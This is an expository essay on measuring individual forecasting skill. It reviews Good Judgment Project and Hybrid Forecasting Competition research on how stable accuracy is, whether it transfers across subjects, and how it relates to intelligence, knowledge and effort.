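In Aldous's model, everyone answers every question once. People in real tournaments skip questions, join late and revise their forecasts, so their average Brier scores aren't directly comparable. The simplest fix is to standardise the scores within each question.

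Suppose scores on an easy question average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, while scores on a hard one average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20. Someone who scores 0.05 on the easy question and someone who scores 0.30 on the hard one both get a standardised score of −1, which means they did equally well relative to the others who answered. But the standardised score depends on who those others were, so a good answer to a question about Turkish monetary policy will look average if only strong forecasters attempt it.

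The Good Judgment Project used a different method for its public rankings, described in *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024). The project scored people for every day that a question was open, carrying their latest forecast forward until they changed it. For the days before someone's first forecast, and for questions they skipped entirely, it filled in the average score of active forecasters in the same experimental condition. Forecasters therefore gained little by waiting for the easy final weeks, but weak forecasters could improve their ranking by skipping questions, because the average score was better than they would have managed.

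*Item response models* take another approach. Psychologists developed them for school tests, in which some items are harder than others and some reveal more about ability. In a common version, a person of ability θ answers an item correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

Here *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its *discrimination*, which measures how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If ability exceeds difficulty by 1, the chance is 73% when *a* is 1 and 95% when *a* is 3.

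Forecasts aren't simply right or wrong, and they get easier over time. Himmelstein and colleagues therefore adapted the model. They first converted each Brier score to a scale of *normalised accuracy*, on which zero corresponds to giving the correct answer of a yes-or-no question a probability of 50%, and higher numbers are better. One reason was that in ordinary Brier scores a few very bad forecasts can swamp the rest of a record. Their model for person *i* forecasting question *j* with time *t* left is

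accuracy = *cⱼ* + (*dⱼ* − *cⱼ*)e^(−*gt*) + λ*ⱼ*θ*ᵢ* + error.

An average forecaster's expected accuracy is *cⱼ* long before the deadline and rises to *dⱼ* at the end, at a speed set by *g*. The last term before the error is the forecaster's ability θ*ᵢ* multiplied by λ*ⱼ*, which measures how much ability matters on that question. Suppose an average forecaster would give the correct answer 50%. A forecaster one standard deviation better would typically give it 69% if λ*ⱼ* is 0.5, but only 54% if λ*ⱼ* is 0.1. With the lower value, their forecasts on that question would be weak evidence of either one's ability.

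A computer estimates all the abilities and question properties together. The model can compare two people who never answered the same question if other forecasters' answers connect their questions. But it is complex, needing several numbers for each question, and can take an hour or more to run.

The team also tried a compromise, a *hierarchical model* that adds up an effect for the person, an effect for the question and an adjustment for timing. It assumes that ability matters equally on all questions, and it runs in seconds.

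### Past accuracy compared with traits

Himmelstein and colleagues applied these methods to the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which IARPA started in 2017 to find good ways to combine human judgment with machine models. The organisers randomly assigned forecasters to the three participating research groups, so people could not choose the group with the best reputation, as some could in the earlier tournaments.

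The research team's forecasters were unpaid volunteers in the competition's 2018 season and paid workers in its 2019 season. Of the 1,939 volunteers assigned to the team in 2018, only 559 made any forecasts, and the main analysis used the 326 who made at least five. Volunteers answered an average of only about 14 of the 188 geopolitical questions. In 2019, the team recruited 547 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, and required them to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session. They answered about 55 of the 398 questions each.

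Before they started forecasting, the volunteers took tests that lasted 51 minutes on average. They solved number series, visual patterns and math problems with tempting wrong answers, and they rated their own open-mindedness and enjoyment of hard thinking. They also took a 50-item quiz on world affairs and said how confident they were in each answer. The paid workers took a shorter version of the tests, with 36 items instead of 106.

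The researchers measured stability by correlating people's accuracy on the half of the questions that resolved first with that on the rest. With standardised scores, the correlation was 0.36 for the volunteers and 0.54 for the paid workers. With the hierarchical model it was 0.40 and 0.60, and with the item response model 0.36 and 0.66. The paid workers may look more consistent only because they answered more questions. By the Spearman–Brown formula, making the volunteers' records 3.9 times as long would raise their correlation under the hierarchical model from 0.40 to about 0.72.

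The tests also predicted accuracy, but only weakly. Together with age, gender and education, they accounted for 14% of the variation in accuracy among volunteers and 11% among paid workers. Education was the best predictor among the volunteers but did not help predict accuracy among the paid workers, only 11% of whom had a bachelor's degree.

The researchers then asked how quickly a record becomes more informative than these traits. They estimated the volunteers' abilities after every 10 resolved questions, up to 80, and used these estimates, along with the traits and measures of activity, to predict accuracy on the remaining 108 questions. Past performance became more useful than traits after 20 questions. After 80, models using the item response estimates accounted for 57% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters, compared with 34% for models using standardised scores. For the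 paid workers, the figures after 200 questions were 53% and 41%.

These percentages describe how well the models fitted the data used to build them. In a harder test, the researchers built the models on earlier questions and used them to predict people's accuracy on later ones. The table shows how the predictions correlated with people's actual accuracy on those later questions.

| Basis of the prediction | Volunteers (64 later questions) | Paid workers (98 later questions) |
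|---|---|---|
| Traits alone | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Past performance, standardised scores | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Past performance, hierarchical model | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Past performance, item response model | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Item response model and traits together | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Once forecasters had a record, adding their traits didn't improve on the item response estimates. The hierarchical model did about as well as the item response model, so most of the benefit came from allowing for timing. A correlation of 0.55 leaves about 70% of the variance in later scores unexplained, though some of that is luck on the later questions, which no method could predict.

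The choice of method mattered even less for combining forecasts. Giving better forecasters more weight lowered the volunteer crowd's Brier score from 0.271 to 0.238 with item response estimates and to 0.251 with standardised scores. It lowered the paid workers' score from 0.339 to between 0.323 and 0.325 with every measure of past accuracy the researchers used.

### From one year to the next

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) found forecasting skills "surprisingly consistent over time" in the Good Judgment Project. Across all its forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next, according to AI Impacts. At that correlation, forecasters who finish well above average one year should on average finish about two-thirds as far above it the next. The superforecasters seemed to be an exception. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving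 Probabilistic Predictions*, the project's main article about them, reports that they defied expectations of a decline two years in a row.

A correlation of 0.65 is too low to explain why 70% of superforecasters kept their status. With that correlation, if scores in both years followed a normal distribution, only about 27% of the people in the top 2% one year would be there again the next. Either something helped the superforecasters stay in the top 2%, or "keeping their status" meant something less strict. AI Impacts takes it to mean staying in the top 2%, but Atanasov and colleagues say that superforecasters kept the title unless they dropped out or asked to leave, so keeping it is not evidence of a good second year.

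Ordinary forecasters are a useful comparison because they received neither the superforecaster title nor elite teammates. Atanasov and colleagues found that these forecasters' rankings correlated at 0.37 between the second and third seasons (412 people) and 0.44 between the third and fourth (244 people). The correlations would probably be higher across the whole field, because the analysis left out anyone who became a superforecaster, and removing the best performers narrows the range of ability.

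Rankings in the project's prediction markets, where people traded with play money, were less stable, at 0.25 and 0.18. One large bet can move a trader far up or down the rankings, so luck matters more. Even so, the top traders did about as well as other new superforecasters when they later joined the elite teams and had to state probabilities.

### Teams, easy questions and effort

A sceptic can accept that the superforecasters stayed ahead but deny that this shows lasting ability, because the advantages they were given could have kept people at the top who would otherwise have slipped. They received a title, elite teammates and invitations to workshops with their travel paid. Barbara Mellers told Luckbox that choosing the superforecasters and forming the teams was "our best, strongest intervention". Members of elite teams were more likely than others to share relevant news and ask their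 teammates questions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*.

Teams probably contributed to the persistence of some people's scores, but they can't explain all of it, because the 515 forecasters whose split records correlated at 0.74 worked alone. Teams also can't explain who qualified as a superforecaster. In the third season, new superforecasters who had earned the title working alone scored about as well as those who had earned it in ordinary teams.

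The fourth season was a better test because the project put 122 superforecasters in a prediction market where they traded independently. Of these, 98 had spent the previous season in ordinary markets or forecasting alone, so elite teams couldn't explain their success. Their market's prices had an average Brier score of 0.173 on the doubled scale, 20% lower than the 0.215 of a market with more than three times as many ordinary traders. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the project didn't assign superforecasters to the market at random and 62% of that season's ordinary forecasters had only just joined. Some of the superforecasters' advantage could therefore have come from experience.

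Choosing easy questions is a weaker explanation, since both standardised scores and the project's own rankings adjust for question difficulty. But these adjustments don't remove every benefit of being selective. Among the 515 independent forecasters, those who attempted more questions tended to have worse standardised scores (the correlation between number of questions and size of error was 0.25). They may have spent too little time on each question, or those who answered fewer may have stuck to questions they understood.

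In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, adjusting for timing with the hierarchical model made people's standing slightly more stable. If good timing were behind the persistence, the adjustment should have made their standing less stable. Atanasov and Himmelstein also scored people separately on their first and last forecasts for each question. Across the two halves of the record, accuracy correlated at 0.68 for first forecasts and 0.83 for last ones, so most of the consistency was present before anyone updated. They suggest that last forecasts are more consistent because they also reflect how diligently people update.

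Effort is the hardest explanation to rule out. Among the volunteers in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the number of forecasts a person had made predicted later accuracy better than past accuracy did until about 40 questions had resolved. Among the paid workers, who had to keep forecasting to be paid, past accuracy was the better predictor from the start. The workers' relative accuracy was also at least as stable as the volunteers', although they differed less in how active they were. So differences in activity aren't needed to produce lasting differences in accuracy. But requiring people to keep forecasting doesn't make them think equally hard about each forecast, and some workers may have been consistently more careful than others. That habit would produce a reliable difference between people for as long as it lasted, but a forecaster who became busy or bored could lose it.

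## Whether forecasting skill carries from one subject to another

The evidence on whether forecasting skill carries from one subject to another is mostly indirect. The records that show some forecasters staying ahead for years mix questions about elections, wars and oil prices, and researchers have rarely scored the subjects separately. Published studies of the Good Judgment Project and its successors don't appear to report any correlation between the same people's accuracy in politics and their accuracy in health, science or sport.

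### What a direct test needs

In a direct test, the same people would forecast in several subjects, preferably at least four, so that researchers could check whether a single factor fits the results. Each subject would also need enough resolved questions to measure accuracy reliably. Judging by the project's independent forecasters, ten questions in a subject would give a reliability of about 0.57, and forty would give about 0.84. If accuracy in two subjects truly correlated at 0.5, the observed correlation would be about 0.29 with ten questions in each subject and 0.42 with forty.

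Correcting for noise would bring both figures back to 0.5 on average, but it would also magnify sampling error. With 200 forecasters and ten questions per subject, the corrected correlation could easily fall between 0.3 and 0.7. Forty questions per subject would narrow the range to roughly 0.36 to 0.64.

It would also help if the organisers assigned the questions. People who choose their own questions tend to pick subjects they know, so a politics enthusiast who tries a question on interest rates will look weak next to the economists who chose it.

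Few tournaments meet these conditions. Volunteers in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition answered about 14 questions each on average, so splitting their records into four subjects would leave three or four questions in each. The Good Judgment Project's data are more promising, since the 743 people in the 2015 analysis by Mellers and colleagues attempted an average of 121 questions over two years. The data are public, so someone could label the questions by subject and compute the correlations.

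Prediction markets have far more data. On Polymarket, where people bet real money on events, sports make up 35% of trading volume, politics 36% and cryptocurrency 19%. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) discusses a study that classified 54,477 Polymarket accounts as skilled. The paper criticizes the published figures for not separating the sports bettors, crypto analysts and weather modelers among them. Separate figures for each category would help, but a test of general skill would also have to follow the same accounts across categories.

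Profit in prediction markets doesn't always reflect accurate forecasting. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues analysed 588 million Polymarket trades in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* and found that successful traders tend to post offers and wait for others to accept them, while unsuccessful traders tend to accept existing offers. A trader could therefore make money on both football and elections by posting offers, without being good at predicting either.

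### Correlations within geopolitics

Mellers and colleagues came closest to a direct test in their 2015 article. They sorted the tournament's 199 questions in three ways: by format, by region (the eurozone, Latin America, China and so on) and by how long they stayed open. They scored each person separately in every category and correlated the scores. In all three sortings, the correlations were positive and a single factor captured what they called "a large proportion of the variance".

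Two of these sortings barely test whether skill carries across subjects. Yes-or-no questions covered every topic in the tournament, and so did questions with several answers. Someone who understood only elections would do well on the election questions in both sets, so scores on the two sets would correlate even without any general skill. Sorting by region is more informative, because the results count against the idea that good forecasters only know one part of the world. But the questions about China and Latin America were still about politics and economics, and the same sponsor chose them.

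Some of the correlation between regions must also come from working conditions. Accuracy correlated at 0.30 with being on a team and at 0.17 with training in probability. The project assigned both at random, so their contributions can be roughly added. If each helped by the same amount in every region, they alone would produce a correlation of about 0.30² + 0.17², or 0.12, between any two regions, which could explain a weak correlation but not a strong one.

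The article also reports a *Cronbach's alpha* of 0.88 for scores on individual questions. Alpha estimates a test's reliability from how well its items correlate with one another. A value this high is good evidence that the differences between forecasters weren't luck, but much weaker evidence of a general skill, because alpha rises with the number of questions. In a tournament with 100 questions on politics and 100 on economics, alpha would also be 0.88 if scores on any two questions within a subject correlated at only 0.07 and scores on questions from different subjects didn't correlate at all. In that case, skill at forecasting politics wouldn't predict skill at forecasting economics.

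Later statistical models often assume a single forecasting ability instead of testing whether there is one. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, gave each of 1,194 forecasters a single ability score based on forecasts of quantities such as US food-price inflation. The scores predicted accuracy well in other rounds of the same study, but this would also happen if forecasters had two unrelated abilities and every round required both in the same proportions. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) makes a similar assumption about the cognitive tests that researchers use to find good forecasters. It acknowledges that a model could include several dimensions but uses one for simplicity.

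### Superforecasters on laboratory tasks

Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, took a different approach. They asked whether superforecasters were also better at judgment tasks that didn't involve predicting world events. Forecasting tournaments measure *correspondence*, the agreement between judgments and facts. The researchers tested three other standards:

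- *coherence*, which means following the rules of logic and probability;
- *consistency*, which means judging similar cases similarly;
- *discrimination*, which means judging different cases differently.

Consistency and discrimination are useful where nobody knows the right answer, as with a judge's sentence or a teacher's grade.

The researchers ran two online surveys six months apart. Fifty-two superforecasters and 35 regular forecasters took both.

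| Group | First survey | Second survey | Forecasting experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 173 | 67 | Top 2% of the tournament, in elite teams |
| Regular forecasters | 75 | 90 | Same tournament, working alone without training |
| Undergraduates | 92 | 186 | None |

Both surveys included a task on verbal probabilities. Participants imagined reading in an intelligence report that an event, such as China taking over a shoal in the South China Sea by the end of 2014, was "likely". They gave their best numerical interpretation of the phrase and the lowest and highest plausible ones. The researchers paired five phrases, from "almost impossible" to "almost certain", with five events.

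A perfectly consistent reader would give "likely" the same meaning whatever the event. Superforecasters were no better at this than regular forecasters or undergraduates, since the event affected all three groups' interpretations to about the same extent. But superforecasters usually gave narrower ranges. In the second survey, their range for "almost certain" was 20 percentage points wide on average, compared with 32 for regular forecasters and 39 for undergraduates. They also placed "almost certain" and "almost impossible" further apart.

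It is unclear how much these advantages reflect good judgment. If the writers of intelligence reports use "likely" loosely, a wide range is the more accurate interpretation. Mellers and colleagues say there is little reason to think good judges *should* put more distance between phrases like "doubtful" and "possible". Superforecasters had also spent much more time than undergraduates putting numbers on uncertain events.

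In the "Espionage Game", one of the coherence tasks, participants had to work out whether the Red Team or the Blue Team had sent an intercepted message, which used a certain cipher and a low radio frequency. Each team had one log of its ciphers and one of its frequencies, and participants could steal two of the four. The better choice was two logs about the same feature, such as both teams' ciphers, because only such a pair allows a proper comparison. A random choice would produce one a third of the time. Superforecasters chose such a pair 41% of the time, regular forecasters 36% and undergraduates 32%, but the differences between the groups were small enough to be chance.

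The groups differed more clearly on two medical puzzles. In the first, a patient had an 80% chance of one disease and a 20% chance of another, and participants chose between two tests. One test was positive for 90% of people with the more likely disease and 20% of people without it. The other was positive for 90% of people with the less likely disease and 10% of people without it. The second test is more informative, but many people prefer a test that will probably confirm what they already suspect. Among superforecasters, 77% chose the better test, compared with 63% of regular forecasters and 54% of undergraduates. The second puzzle offered a scan that could not change the patient's treatment. Of the same three groups, 71%, 63% and 38% correctly declined it, though the difference between the two groups of forecasters could be due to chance.

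The largest differences were on five problems that call for Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. In one, 1% of women at a routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. Out of 10,000 women, 80 with cancer and about 950 without it will test positive, so a woman who tests positive has about an 8% chance of having cancer (80/1,030).

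| Problem | Superforecasters correct | Regular forecasters correct | Undergraduates correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |
| Cookie from one of two jars | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| Cracked engine part | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Mammogram | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Ball from one of two urns | 34% | 13% | 5% |

When superforecasters got these problems wrong, their answers were about as far off as other people's wrong answers. If superforecasters had better intuitions about probability, even their wrong answers should have been closer. It seems more likely that some people know a method for solving these problems and others don't. The regular forecasters in this comparison had received no training in probability, so part of the gap may come from teaching or practice.

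The researchers suggested that good judgment may be more unified than psychologists had thought. Across all participants, scores for coherence, consistency and discrimination correlated with one another at between 0.08 and 0.39, with an average of 0.20. A composite of the scores correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. Correcting for unreliability raised these figures to 0.73 and 0.84 (0.82 in the article's discussion).

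The corrected figures are probably too high. The researchers measured the composite's reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which here depends on how strongly the different measures correlate. In the second survey, the three correlations averaged 0.26, which gives an alpha of about 0.52, and dividing 0.60 by the square root of 0.52 gives roughly the published result. This correction treats everything the three measures don't have in common as noise, but some of it may be real differences between coherence and consistency as skills. The correlations were also calculated across all three groups combined, so they partly reflect differences between graduates in their late thirties and students of about 20.

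In the study, people who forecast geopolitics well also tended to reason well about made-up diseases and urns. The study had no forecasts from a second subject to score, so it doesn't show that these people would forecast real epidemics well.

### Experts inside and outside their fields

Tetlock's earlier research did compare forecasts in different fields. Over about 20 years, Tetlock collected 82,361 probability estimates from 284 experts who averaged more than 12 years in their specialities, according to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019). *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* explains that the experts typically divided ten points among three possible outcomes to show how likely they thought each was. For example, the outcomes might be that a country's growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher.

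On average, experts did about as well as "dilettantes", and both did better than undergraduates, according to a summary by the investment research firm CXO Advisory. The "dilettantes" were also highly educated experts, but they were forecasting outside their own precise area. Some popular accounts, including *How accurate are the experts on TV?*, go further and say that experts did better outside their fields than inside them.

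This result is about averages, so it doesn't show whether the same people did well in both settings. The best experts could still be the best everywhere if every expert did slightly worse outside their own field, and the rankings could change completely even if nobody did worse on average. A less famous but more relevant finding, according to CXO Advisory, is that the people who outperformed others in their own fields also outperformed them elsewhere. This is evidence that performance is positively correlated across fields, though all of the fields were within politics and economics.

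Studies comparing generalist forecasters with specialists are another source of evidence. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), the research consultancy Arb reviewed all the studies of this kind it could find. It found surprisingly few, and thought many were poorly analysed or reported.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts and US intelligence analysts' prediction market | Project's error score about 35% lower (0.15 against 0.23) |
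| Project's own prediction market and the analysts' market | About the same |
| Average of the project's forecasters and the analysts' market | Project notably worse |
| Forecasters and health professionals | About the same |
| A crowd of forecasters and a crowd of health experts (unpublished) | Forecasters about 3% better |

The first row is the basis for a famous but incorrect claim, repeated in the 2017 article by Mellers and colleagues, that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. The study, by Goldstein and colleagues, had no group made up only of superforecasters. Its winning method combined forecasts from a selection of the project's forecasters, gave more weight to those with good records, and pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. The researchers picked this method after seeing which one did best. When the project's forecasters and the analysts both used a prediction market,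 the difference nearly disappeared, so much of the gap probably came from how the project combined forecasts.

The analysts may not have been experts on the questions, either. Christian Ruhl pointed out in response to the review that intelligence analysts tend to be specialists, while the tournament covered many subjects. A specialist on the Horn of Africa could have been forecasting the price of the rouble. The study therefore can't show how generalists compare with people answering questions in their own fields.

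Other comparisons had different problems. One relied on written intelligence reports, so five readers had to turn the reports' words into probabilities. The readers' accuracy scores on these translated forecasts correlated at 0.98 with their scores on their own forecasts, so how accurate a report seemed depended heavily on who read it. Another study matched 152 forecasts from the analysts' market, individual intelligence experts and the public betting site InTrade. InTrade scored so well that its typical forecast must have been below 4% or above 96%, and the reviewers suspected that this was due to easy questions or luck.

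The health studies are the best evidence that generalists can match specialists in an unfamiliar subject. But a tie between two groups doesn't show that the best political forecasters would also be the best at health. The generalists could have matched the specialists by reading their published work. Some evidence also suggests that a good reputation doesn't always carry over. In the Foretell tournament, a team that included Yagudin had a relative Brier score four times better than a team of designated "top forecasters".

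technicalities and colleagues thought expertise might matter more in complex technical fields. They put the chance at 40% that machine learning is a field where expertise pays off significantly, making competent practitioners who like forecasting a better choice than generalists. Hatch replied that the best results come from combining superforecasters and experts.

### What could produce the correlations

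If someone ran the direct test and found that people's accuracy was positively correlated across all the subjects, the obvious explanation would be a *common cause*, something about each person that affects their accuracy in every subject, such as talent, intelligence or time spent on research.

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's pattern could appear without any common cause. Thomson supposed that the mind has many small, independent elements and that each test draws on some of them. Two tests then correlate because they draw on some of the same elements.

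The invented correlations between elections, conflict and economics fit this explanation exactly. Suppose there are 100 independent small skills, all equally important. Forecasting elections uses a random 64 of them, forecasting conflict uses 49 and forecasting economics uses 36. Elections and conflict will share about 0.64 × 49, or 31, of these skills. The correlation between two such scores is the number of shared skills divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

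31.4 / √(64 × 49) = 0.56.

The same calculation gives correlations of 0.48 for elections and economics and 0.42 for conflict and economics. A single factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 produced the same correlations earlier, so no analysis of the table could distinguish the two explanations.

Thomson's explanation is plausible for forecasting because researchers can name some of the small skills. One account of *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* lists tasks that help identify good forecasters, such as continuing a pattern, revising a probability after new evidence, and recognizing that 1 in 10 is a better chance than 9 in 100. If accuracy depends on many skills like these, a forecaster's advantage in a new subject will depend on how many of them that subject requires. Accuracy in a subject that uses only ten of the 100 skills would correlate with accuracy on elections at about 0.25.

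A third explanation, *mutualism*, is that skills start out unrelated and strengthen one another as people learn. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed this for intelligence in 2006. In forecasting, someone who learns how central banks work will understand elections better, and someone who follows elections will be better at predicting budgets. In a simple version, a person's final skill in each subject equals a starting aptitude plus a fraction *m* of their skill in the other subject:

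elections = *A* + *m* × economics,

economics = *B* + *m* × elections.

If the aptitudes *A* and *B* are unrelated and vary equally, the final skills still correlate at 2*m*/(1 + *m*²), which is 0.47 when *m* is 0.25.

Two further explanations are specific to forecasting. One is *shared habits*, meaning that a forecaster uses probabilities in similar ways across subjects. Suppose two people both know that certain events have a 70% chance of happening, but one of them habitually exaggerates and says 90%. Their expected Brier scores will be 0.21 and 0.25, where lower is better. The second person will do worse on elections, epidemics and football, although both know the same things about each. A habit of starting from base rates would also help in every subject.

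Some evidence for such habits comes from how people write. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) studied 2,284 users of Good Judgment's public website who had explained their forecasts. The 500 most accurate users expressed uncertainty more often, cited outside sources more often and referred more to past events than the 500 least accurate. The paper also studied company earnings forecasts, but these came from professional analysts, not the website's users, so they can't show whether individuals keep their habits when they change subject.

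Research on *metacognition*, people's awareness of their own thinking, suggests that confidence carries over between tasks more reliably than ability does. In *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population*, 473 people did two tasks. Their overall confidence correlated at 0.52 between the tasks, compared with 0.26 for their performance and 0.16 for their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. According to the paper, confidence may look more consistent only because it is easier to measure.

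Other results point the other way. *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* describes an experiment in which people's ability to tell when they were right correlated at 0.71 between two perceptual tasks, while their performance hardly correlated (0.05). Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) point out in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* that many earlier studies may have been too small to detect such a general ability. None of these experiments involved forecasting, but they show that people's skill at judging their own answers can carry over from one task to another even when their skill at the tasks does not.

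Whether a good habit counts as forecasting ability is partly a matter of definition. Someone who never exaggerates forecasts better in any subject where exaggeration hurts accuracy. But general caution about extreme probabilities would hurt accuracy in a subject where most events are either nearly certain to happen or nearly certain not to.

The remaining explanation is that the questions are too alike. One tournament question asked whether the price of Brent crude oil would exceed $115 by a certain date, and the question about bird flu in China also had a numerical threshold. Although one is about economics and the other about health, a forecaster can approach both by checking how far the current figure is from the threshold and how often it has moved that far in the time available. A correlation in accuracy between them might not extend to a question about whether a drug will pass its clinical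 trial.

Luck can also affect scores in different subjects together when the questions come from the same period, because people who expect little change do well across subjects in a quiet year. The correction for unreliability assumes that errors in different subjects are unrelated, so it would exaggerate the effect of this shared luck, which would look like shared ability.

### Data that would separate the explanations

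More than one of these explanations may be true. They can be separated because each implies that the correlations should change under different conditions.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Common cause | Changing the cause changes accuracy in every subject |
| Many small skills | Training one small skill helps only in the subjects that use it |
| Mutualism | Subjects correlate weakly among beginners and more strongly with experience |
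| Shared habits | Correlations shrink after correcting for each person's overconfidence |
| Questions too alike | Correlations shrink as the questions become less similar |

The last two are the easiest to check. Researchers could use a person's political forecasts to estimate how much they exaggerate, then correct their economic forecasts for it before scoring them. Alternatively, they could ignore the exact probabilities and count how often a person gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. Exaggerating every forecast to the same degree doesn't change which event gets the higher probability. Knowing base rates would still improve a person's score, because coups are rarer than re-elections, so the fairest comparisons would be between events with similar base rates.

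Researchers could test for shared luck by correlating accuracy in politics in one year with accuracy in economics in another. They could test for the effect of similar questions by adding subjects that have little in common with geopolitics and varying the form of the questions within each subject. If accuracy correlates less between two political questions with different forms than between a political and an economic question with the same form, form matters more than subject.

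Testing mutualism, the idea that skills in different subjects strengthen each other, requires following beginners over time. A growing correlation between their accuracy in different subjects wouldn't be enough evidence, because the correlation could also grow as records get longer and more reliable, or as people who lose interest drop out. A better test would randomly assign some beginners to practise on elections and others to practise on epidemics, then test both groups on both subjects. If mutualism is right, practice in one subject should eventually improve accuracy in the other. Researchers would still have to rule out the possibility that people had simply learned better habits.

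Of the possible explanations for why some people forecast well across subjects, a single common cause and a collection of small skills are the hardest to tell apart. Researchers could measure the small skills directly and check whether, among people who score equally on all of them, those who forecast better in one subject still tend to forecast better in others. If they do, either something else connects the subjects or the researchers have missed some of the skills. Training experiments are more informative. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some forecasters to training in base rates, historical trends and averaging several estimates, which improved their overall accuracy. Breaking down that improvement by subject would show whether it was similar everywhere or largest where historical data are plentiful.

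## Whether forecasting ability is more than intelligence, knowledge and effort

People who are intelligent, know a lot about world affairs, or often revise their forecasts tend to forecast somewhat better than others. To show that forecasting is a separate skill, researchers need a measure that predicts accuracy even among people who are equal in these respects. Psychologists say such a measure has *incremental validity*, meaning that it improves predictions that already use the existing measures.

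### What a new test has to add

An intelligence test's squared correlation with accuracy is the share of the variance in accuracy that it accounts for alone. A new test has incremental validity if the two tests together account for a larger share. If they correlate with accuracy at *r*₁ and *r*₂, and with each other at *r*₁₂, their joint share is

*R*² = (*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2*r*₁*r*₂*r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²).

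Suppose an intelligence test and a new test each correlate with accuracy at 0.4, so each alone accounts for 16% of the variance in accuracy. If the tests correlate with each other at 0.2, they account for 27% together, so the new test adds 11 percentage points to the intelligence test. If they correlate at 0.7, they account for 19% together, and the new test adds only three points, although it still accounts for 16% alone.

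A test can also appear to add something when it measures nothing new. Suppose intelligence correlates with accuracy at 0.6 and the rest is luck. An intelligence test with a reliability of 0.7 then accounts for 25% of the variance in accuracy. Adding a second, equally reliable intelligence test raises this to 30%, because the errors in the two tests partly cancel out. A researcher who labelled the second test "foresight" would find that it predicted accuracy even after controlling for scores on the first.

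### Predictors of accuracy in the Good Judgment Project

In their 2015 article, Mellers and colleagues measured intelligence, knowledge and effort in the same people. They analysed more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events by 743 people, who had each taken part in both of the tournament's first two years and made at least 30 forecasts. They left out the superforecasters because working in elite teams had given them a very different experience, but including them didn't change the results.

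Differences in accuracy appeared early and lasted. The researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when participants had attempted only about 15 of them on average. Over the other 174 questions, the top 100 stayed ahead by an average of 0.54 standard deviations.

The table shows how each predictor correlated with accuracy. Positive numbers mean that people who scored higher on the predictor forecast better.

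| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Visual pattern puzzles (Raven's matrices) | 0.23 |
| Problems with tempting wrong answers (two tests) | 0.15 and 0.14 |
| Numeracy | 0.09 |
| **Intelligence (these tests combined)** | **0.22** |
| **Political knowledge (two quizzes combined)** | **0.22** |
| Open-mindedness, as people rated it themselves | 0.10 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
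| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 |
| Number of questions attempted | −0.07 |

The numeracy result is weak evidence about the role of numeracy, because the test had only three problems, at least 86% of participants solved each one, and its reliability was 0.11. The other intelligence tests worked better, but nearly all the participants were intelligent. They averaged 2.10 out of 3 on a test of problems with tempting wrong answers, close to the 2.18 average for students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Intelligence would probably matter more in a group whose intelligence varied more.

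The researchers then grouped the predictors into traits (intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness), working conditions (training and teams), and behaviour (time spent and number of forecasts per question). Squaring the multiple correlation for each combination gives the share of the variance in accuracy it accounts for.

| Predictors used | Share of variance in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Traits | 10% |
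| Working conditions | 12% |
| Behaviour | 29% |
| Traits and working conditions | 20% |
| Traits and behaviour | 34% |
| Working conditions and behaviour | 34% |
| All three | 41% |

Behaviour adds 21 percentage points to a prediction that already uses traits and working conditions, while traits add only about seven points to one that already uses behaviour and working conditions. All these shares would be somewhat lower for a new set of people, because the researchers tested the predictions on the same data they used to fit them.

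The accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.88, which means that 88% of the variation in them was not luck. The predictors accounted for 41%, leaving 47% that nothing the researchers measured could explain. Some of that 47% could reflect a separate talent for forecasting, but it could also reflect intelligence that the short tests missed or work that the project didn't record. The project measured time spent only in the second year, and counted only how long people viewed a question before forecasting, so it would have missed an hour spent reading the *Financial Times* every morning.

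Frequent updating was the best single predictor of accuracy, but it seems to reflect diligence more than talent. When Mellers and colleagues scored only first forecasts and controlled for the other predictors, updating no longer predicted accuracy, while intelligence, knowledge and working conditions still did. If frequent updaters had been more talented, their first forecasts should have been better too. They gained by returning to a question when there was more news and less time for things to change.

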